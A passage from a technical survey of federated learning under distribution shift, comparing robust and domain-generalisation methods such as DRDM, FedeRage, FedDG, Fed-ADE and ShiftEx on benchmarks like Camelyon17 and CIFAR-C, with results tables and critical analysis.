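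In the published version, Reisizadeh and colleagues added a test with 100 clients, in which FedRobust kept its lead across a wide range of changes. They also argued that the affine model is practical for images because a camera's imperfections affect all its pictures. But when clients took five model steps between rounds of averaging, FedRobust no longer outperformed adversarial training, though it still clearly beat FedAvg.

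### Successors and FedAvg

Recent work still assumes that the mixture of clients is unknown. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats each client's true distribution as unknown, since the client has only a sample from it. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) makes the same assumptions and notes that the mixture's weights may differ from the clients' shares of the data.

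Other successors try to make minimax training work with several local steps. DRFA, an earlier method of this kind, samples clients in proportion to their mixture weights and updates those weights only once per round. Its theory was well received, but the NeurIPS meta-review of *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (2020) raised serious concerns about experiments in which trivial baselines could beat the methods tested.

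Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, add a correction for client drift. In their method, DRDM, each client minimises

$$L_k(w) - \langle g_k, w\rangle + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - \bar w\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar w$ is the global model and $g_k$ is the client's stored estimate of its own gradient. The last term is the FedProx penalty. The middle term cancels the pull of the client's own data, much as a control variate does in SCAFFOLD.

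The tests of DRDM used 30 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. On K-MNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters, DRDM had the highest average accuracy and the highest accuracy on the worst client, and FedAvg had the lowest of both. DRDM also beat DRFA, which has no drift correction, and SCAFFOLD, which does not protect the worst client, so combining drift correction with protection for the worst client seems to help. More local steps also reduced communication. DRDM needed 48 rounds to reach 85% accuracy on the worst client with five local steps, and 25 rounds with thirty.

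Agnostic training also assumes that the server can reach every client and weight it as it likes. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FedeRage*, drop this assumption. They consider clients that take part at unknown and unequal rates, so that FedAvg favours those that are often available. Their method minimises a combination of the average loss and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of batches:

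$$(1-\gamma)\,\text{average loss} + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

CVaR is the worst-case average loss when no batch can have more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, so it is milder than a full minimax objective. Each client keeps a threshold and multiplies the gradient by $1-\gamma+\gamma/\alpha$ when a batch's loss is above it, and by $1-\gamma$ otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, these factors are 5.5 and 0.5. The threshold adds only one number to each message.

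The larger factor also multiplies the bound on how far training is from the optimum. Rahimi and Kalogerias call this the price of risk aversion. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so a factor of 5.5 means about 30 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. In their experiments, however, FedeRage reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds than competing methods.

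Those experiments used 30 clients, three of which took part in each round. When all clients were equally available, SCAFFOLD had slightly higher average accuracy than FedeRage on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but its results varied more between runs. FedeRage did better on CIFAR-10. When three clients with the rarest classes were seldom available, FedeRage beat FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD on all three datasets and remained accurate on those clients. Rahimi and Kalogerias leave a formal comparison with the minimax objective open.

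Both sets of experiments used label skew, and FedeRage's clients held at most two classes each. The gains over FedAvg may be smaller under covariate shift, because a flexible network can then fit every client at once.

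## A site that took no part in training

Minimax training minimizes the global model's worst-case loss over all mixtures of the clients' distributions. But a new hospital's distribution may lie outside all of these mixtures if its scanners or patients are unlike those of any client.

The regression with clients A and B, whose inputs have means of −1 and +1, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new site C has inputs with a mean of 3 and the same relation $y = x^2$. The minimax line, $y = 2$, has an error of 6 on every mixture of A and B but an error of 102 on C. Of all these mixtures, B alone produces the best line for C, and that line still has an error of 34. C's own best line, $y = 6x - 8$, has an error of 2.

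Reweighting by density ratios could in principle close this gap, since a normal distribution gives every input some density. But 1,000 of B's examples would count as only 18 from C. For a site with a mean of 5, matching one example would take about 8.9 million of B's. If the clients' inputs had a limited range, they might have no examples in the site's range to reweight.

Adding the quadratic term would leave only the error from noisy labels. With $n$ pooled examples from A and B and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the quadratic model's error is $3\sigma^2/n$ on B and $23\sigma^2/n$ on C. The error on C is almost eight times as large as on B, but it shrinks as A and B collect more data. Performance at a new site therefore depends on whether the model extrapolates correctly, which nobody can check with data from A and B alone.

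### The participation gap

The participation gap of Yuan and colleagues is the further loss on clients that took no part in training. If $K$ clients from a population $\mathcal P$ take part and all clients count equally, the gap for a model $w$ is

$$\mathbb E_{c\sim\mathcal P}\big[R_c(w)\big] - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(w),$$

where $R_c(w)$ is the model's expected loss on new data from client $c$. The gap is zero if all clients have the same distribution.

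An experimenter might measure the participation gap by holding out 20% of the clients and then 20% of the examples at each remaining client. Both are needed because holding out only clients would mix the gap with overfitting to the training examples, and an experiment that held out only examples could not measure the gap.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the six tasks of Yuan and colleagues. EMNIST-62 contains handwritten letters as well as digits. The last two tasks are to predict the next character in Shakespeare and the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum.

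| Task | Known clients, new data | New clients | Participation gap | Gap under central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST-62 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The gaps are about as large when a single computer trains on all the participating clients' data, so they must come mainly from which clients supplied data. A better way of averaging would probably not remove them.

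As more clients took part in training, accuracy on new clients rose and the gap tended to shrink. Some of that improvement came from having more data, so Yuan and colleagues also ran a comparison with the total amount of data fixed. They trained one model on 5% of the writers in EMNIST, using 128 digits from each, and another on 80% of the writers, using 8 digits from each. The model trained on more writers was more accurate both on new digits from writers in its training data and on writers it had never seen.

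The gaps are small partly because, with thousands of writers, an unseen writer usually resembles someone in the training data. A new hospital is less likely to resemble a member of a federation of only four.

### Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a collection of digitised tissue slides from five hospitals, used to train models that detect breast cancer. These models classify small patches of each slide as tumour or normal tissue. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue and which scanners they use, so similar tissue can have different colours. Castro and colleagues call this kind of difference acquisition shift, which is not necessarily covariate shift.

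*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) gives the most systematic comparison. Domain generalisation means training on data from several sources, called domains, so that the model works on a source it has never seen. The benchmark uses three of the hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing the model and the fifth for the final test. It divides the training images among 100 clients, and a parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the clients differ. At $\lambda = 1$ every client has the same mix of images from the three hospitals, and at $\lambda = 0$ each client has images from only one.

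Four of the methods it tests were designed for federated domain generalisation.

- **FedDG** lets clients exchange the amplitude spectra of their images. These record the strength of each spatial frequency and carry much of an image's style.
- **FedADG** trains a generator and a discriminator at each client, besides the classifier, to bring the clients' features closer to a common distribution.
- **FedSR** adds two penalties to local training, which each client can compute from its own data.
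- **FedGMA** changes the server's averaging. It gives more weight to the parameter changes on whose direction most clients agree.

The table gives their accuracy in per cent. FedAvg here uses the Adam optimiser. For comparison, the last column shows results for CelebA, where the model predicts celebrities' hair colour from photographs and the domains are men and women. CelebA's test set is a subgroup of the training population, not a new source.

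| Method | Camelyon17, $\lambda = 1$ | Camelyon17, $\lambda = 0$ | CelebA, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 94.9 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| FedProx | 93.9 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 94.2 | 93.2 | 80.0 |
| Minimax training | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.8 |
| FedDG | 86.3 | 86.9 | 46.4 |
| FedADG | 93.6 | 92.6 | 60.0 |
| FedSR | 93.4 | 92.5 | 38.3 |
| FedGMA | 90.1 | 81.5 | 48.7 |

None of the four special methods beats FedAvg on the unseen hospital, and neither does minimax training. Minimax training nearly doubles FedAvg's score on CelebA, but there the training data includes the test group. The CelebA scores seem to be for the worst subgroup, which would explain how FedProx could score zero.

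Bai and colleagues also adapted six methods from ordinary domain generalisation to federated training. The best of them, GroupDRO, scored 95.3% at $\lambda = 0.1$, against 95.0% for FedAvg, a difference smaller than the variation between FedAvg's runs. These methods compare domains, but in this benchmark each client applies them only to its own data. If every client is a single hospital, each has only one domain, and the methods reduce to ordinary training.

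The benchmark may underestimate some of the special methods. It used only eight combinations of settings for each method, which is few for FedADG because it has tens of adjustable settings. Camelyon17 also leaves little room for improvement in this setup, since a model trained without the test hospital reached 96.9% of the accuracy of a model that had also trained on most of that hospital's images. But FedAvg kept its lead on the much harder task of recognising animals in wildlife camera photographs, where the corresponding figure was 44.9%. At $\lambda = 0$, FedAvg's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.196, compared with 0.167 for the best of the four special methods.

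A model trained centrally on the three hospitals' images scored 90.3% on the unseen hospital, 4.6 points lower than FedAvg at $\lambda = 1$. On new images from the three training hospitals, the two methods did equally well. Federated averaging may therefore have kept the model from relying too much on features specific to those hospitals. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They kept computation fixed and varied how often the server averaged. Accuracy on the unseen style was highest with only ten rounds. More frequent averaging reduces client drift, but that apparently does not always help on a new source.

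### The number of clients and the choice of validation data

Many tests of federated domain generalisation use one client per domain, so they have only three or four clients. Bai and colleagues varied the number of clients on PACS, training for 50 rounds with one local pass per round. As the number rose from 1 to 200, accuracy on the unseen style fell from about 90% to as little as 10% for some methods. FedADG and FedSR failed with more than 20 clients. The methods adapted from ordinary domain generalisation lost much of their accuracy with ten or more, even when all clients had the same mix of styles. The accuracy of FedAvg and FedDG stayed roughly level.

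The small amount of data per client is probably part of the explanation. The benchmark trains on about 5,000 cartoons and sketches, so each of 200 clients has about 25, which is little for training a generator or estimating how features vary. Tests with four clients are realistic for a network of hospitals, but a method that works with four clients may be useless for phones.

The choice of validation data matters because accuracy at known sites and accuracy at a new one can peak at different times. More averaging usually improves accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals, but on PACS the best model for an unseen style came after only ten rounds. Bai and colleagues recommend keeping one hospital out of training and stopping when accuracy there is highest. They found that this gave a better model in most cases than validating on held-out data from the training sites.

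They make an exception for federations with only two or three domains, and suggest considering validation data from the training domains instead. With few hospitals, accuracy at a single validation hospital may poorly predict accuracy at the next one, and reserving that hospital removes a large share of the training data. The published tables all use the held-out domain for validation, so they do not show whether validating on the training domains would change the ranking of the methods. On FEMNIST, where writers differ little in ways that matter to the task, the choice of validation data made no difference to accuracy.

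### Later results for each hospital

Later papers usually hold out each of the five hospitals in turn and treat the other four as clients. *Efficiently Assemble Normalization Layers and Regularization for Federated Domain Generalization* (2024) combines FedAvg with two general methods. MixStyle mixes the feature means and standard deviations of different images, and RSC hides the features the network relies on most. *FedDAG* (2025) also reports results for plain FedAvg. The table shows accuracy in per cent at each held-out hospital, in the papers' order.

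| Method and source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, 2024 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 94.2 | 81.0 | 90.8 |
| FedAvg with MixStyle, 2024 | 91.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| FedAvg with RSC, 2024 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| FedAvg, *FedDAG* | 91.4 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 80.9 |

RSC's higher average comes entirely from the fifth hospital, where it scores 12.3 points higher than FedAvg. Across the other four, FedAvg averages 93.2% and RSC 91.0%. A method like RSC might still suit a federation that cares most about worst-case accuracy, since RSC's lowest accuracy is 88.3% and FedAvg's is 81.0%.

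The two averages for plain FedAvg differ by 10 points, far more than the methods differ from one another within the 2024 paper. The network, training settings and image preparation can therefore matter more than the choice of method, and scores from different papers are not comparable. For example, the newest paper, *FedStain* (2026), reports 95.0% at hospital 4, which it describes as the hardest. Its method is based on detailed statistics of how tissue is stained, and it beats FedAvg, FedProx and three domain-generalisation methods there by a large margin. But if the papers number the hospitals in the same way, plain FedAvg had already reached 94.2% there in the 2024 paper, and only 81.8% in *FedDAG*.

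Five hospitals are also too few for a precise forecast. The five accuracies for FedAvg in *FedDAG* have a standard deviation of 7 points, so the accuracy at a sixth hospital could easily be 10 points above or below the average.

*FedDAG* reports that FedAvg's area under the ROC curve was 90.7% at hospital 2 and 89.0% at hospital 3, so it ranked patches by their risk of containing a tumour almost equally well at both. Yet its accuracy was 80.3% at hospital 2 and 71.4% at hospital 3. One likely reason is that the usual cut-off between tumour and normal tissue was wrong for hospital 3. If so, a few labelled patches might be enough to correct much of the error.

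### Pretrained starting points

A federation can start from a model already trained on a large public dataset. This may help at a new site, because the public data may cover colours and textures that no client has. The choice of pretraining data can also do harm, as Park, Joe and colleagues (2026) found in *Fed-ADE*. They pretrained networks on ordinary CIFAR images and then let 100 clients adapt them, without labels, to corrupted versions of such images.

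When all classes were equally common in pretraining, average accuracy after adaptation was 65.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on CIFAR-100-C. When some classes were much more common than others, following a bell curve, it was 59.9% and 44.4%. The clients always assumed that the classes had been equally common, and this mistaken assumption may account for part of the loss. The experiments show that the content of the pretraining data matters, but they do not measure the benefit of pretraining itself because they include no networks that started from random parameters.

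### Setting the learning rate from the shift

A new site often has plenty of images but no labels. The simplest way to adapt the model is to recompute its normalisation statistics from those images. Fed-ADE goes further by continuing to train the network, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that depends on how fast a client's data are changing. At every time step $t$, each participating client does the following.

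1. It averages the network's predicted class probabilities over its current images to get a vector $q_t$. It also averages the images' internal features, scaled to length 1, to get $z_t$.
2. It compares both vectors with those from the previous time step:
$$S_t = \tfrac12\Big[\big(1-\cos(q_{t-1},q_t)\big) + \tfrac12\big(1-\cos(z_{t-1},z_t)\big)\Big].$$
3. It sets the learning rate to $\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + (\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\,S_t$.
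4. It trains the network with this rate and sends only the lower layers to the server for averaging. It then trains its own final layers again.

For images, the learning rate can range from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, but in practice it probably stays near the bottom. For example, with two classes and unchanged features, a large shift in the average prediction, from 50% each to 80% and 20%, gives an $S_t$ of only 0.07 and raises the learning rate to $1.2\times10^{-5}$.

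In the tests on corrupted images, each client had its own type of corruption, such as blur or noise, and its severity changed over time. The table shows accuracy averaged over four patterns of change. Fed-POE is an earlier method that combines a locally tuned model with several past global models.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-POE | 46.6 | 29.5 |
| Fixed rate, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 63.4 | 44.5 |
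| Fixed rate, $10^{-5}$ | 64.1 | 43.0 |
| Fixed rate, $10^{-4}$ | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| Fed-ADE | 65.1 | 46.5 |

Fed-ADE beats the best fixed learning rate by 0.5 to 2.8 points of accuracy, depending on the dataset and the pattern of change. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to find that fixed rate, which is hard without labels, and a rate that is too high can lower accuracy by 25 points. The comparison leaves out the pretrained network without adaptation, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from adapting.

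Adaptation may contribute little here. Park and colleagues have no labels for the new images, so they cannot compute the loss on them. They instead estimate how common each class now is and use these estimates to reweight the losses on the original labelled images. The estimate is $M^{-1}\hat q$, where $\hat q$ contains the shares of the predicted classes and $M$ describes how often the pretrained network confuses each class with each other one. This correction is sound for label shift. Under covariate shift, however, the network never learns directly from the corrupted images, which affect training only through the estimated class shares.

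The estimated shares can also be wrong. Suppose the pretrained network recognises 90% of cats and 80% of dogs, and blur lowers the rate for cats to 60%. If half of a client's images show cats, the network labels 40% of all images as cats. The formula still uses the old error rates, so it estimates the share of cats at 29%, and training would then wrongly favour dogs.

The paper's theory does not remove these doubts, because one of its theorems cannot be correct as stated. The theorem implies that for perfect predictions, the sum of $1-\cos(q_{t-1},q_t)$ over time equals the total change in the class shares. In the example with 50% and 80%, the sum is 0.14 but the total change is 0.6.

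The method's main weakness for a new hospital is that $S_t$ compares a client with its own recent past. If the hospital's images differ greatly from the training data but are stable over time, $S_t$ is near zero and the method uses its lowest learning rate.

### A separate model for each kind of input

In *Shift Happens*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) replace the single global model with several models, called experts. Their method, ShiftEx, assigns one expert to each client. An ordinary mixture of experts uses another network to choose an expert for each input, but training that network would require pooled data. ShiftEx divides time into windows and repeats the following steps.

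1. Each client passes its new data through its current model and compares the resulting features with those from the previous window, using the maximum mean discrepancy. It also compares the shares of each label.
2. The client sends summaries of its features and labels to the server, along with the two scores. If either score exceeds a threshold, the server treats the client as shifted.
3. The server groups shifted clients with similar features.
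4. If a group's features are close to those on which an existing expert was trained, the group gets that expert and continues to train it. Otherwise the group trains a new expert, starting from a copy of the initial model.
5. The server merges experts whose parameters have become very similar.

Bhope and colleagues tested ShiftEx with 200 clients, or 50 for FMoW, a set of satellite images. In each window, half of the clients received data from a new distribution. FedDrift also keeps several models but groups clients by their losses. It was the best competing method in the last window on every dataset below. The table gives the highest accuracy in the last window.

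| Data | FedProx | FedDrift | ShiftEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 37.0 | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 36.3 | 51.4 | 59.9 |
| FEMNIST | 58.2 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 59.2 | 64.1 | 69.0 |

On FMoW, FedProx had an accuracy of 63.5% in the first window after a shift and became less accurate in every later window, while ShiftEx stayed near 66%. Separate experts thus seem to prevent new data from making the model less accurate for other clients. The gains do not reflect covariate shift alone, since the label shares also changed in three of the four datasets.

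ShiftEx does not reduce the initial drop in accuracy after a shift. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, its accuracy fell by 35 points after the first change, compared with 27 for FedProx. ShiftEx then took 29 rounds to regain 95% of its earlier accuracy, and FedProx had not done so after 40. Patients who arrive at a hospital during those rounds would get the less accurate model.

The recovery also depends on labels, because the clients train the experts on labelled data. Detecting a change in the inputs requires no labels, but a site without them could at most receive the existing expert whose training features are closest to its own. Bhope and colleagues list other limits, including that the number of experts may grow when clients differ greatly and that clients must report honestly. By the last window, the server had five experts for FMoW and six for Tiny-ImageNet-C.

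A single new hospital would fare badly under these rules. It has no earlier data for comparison in its first window, so the algorithm sets both of its scores to zero and does not treat it as shifted. If its data change later and no other client resembles it, its group may be too small to train a shared expert, in which case the hospital has to tune a model on its own labelled data.
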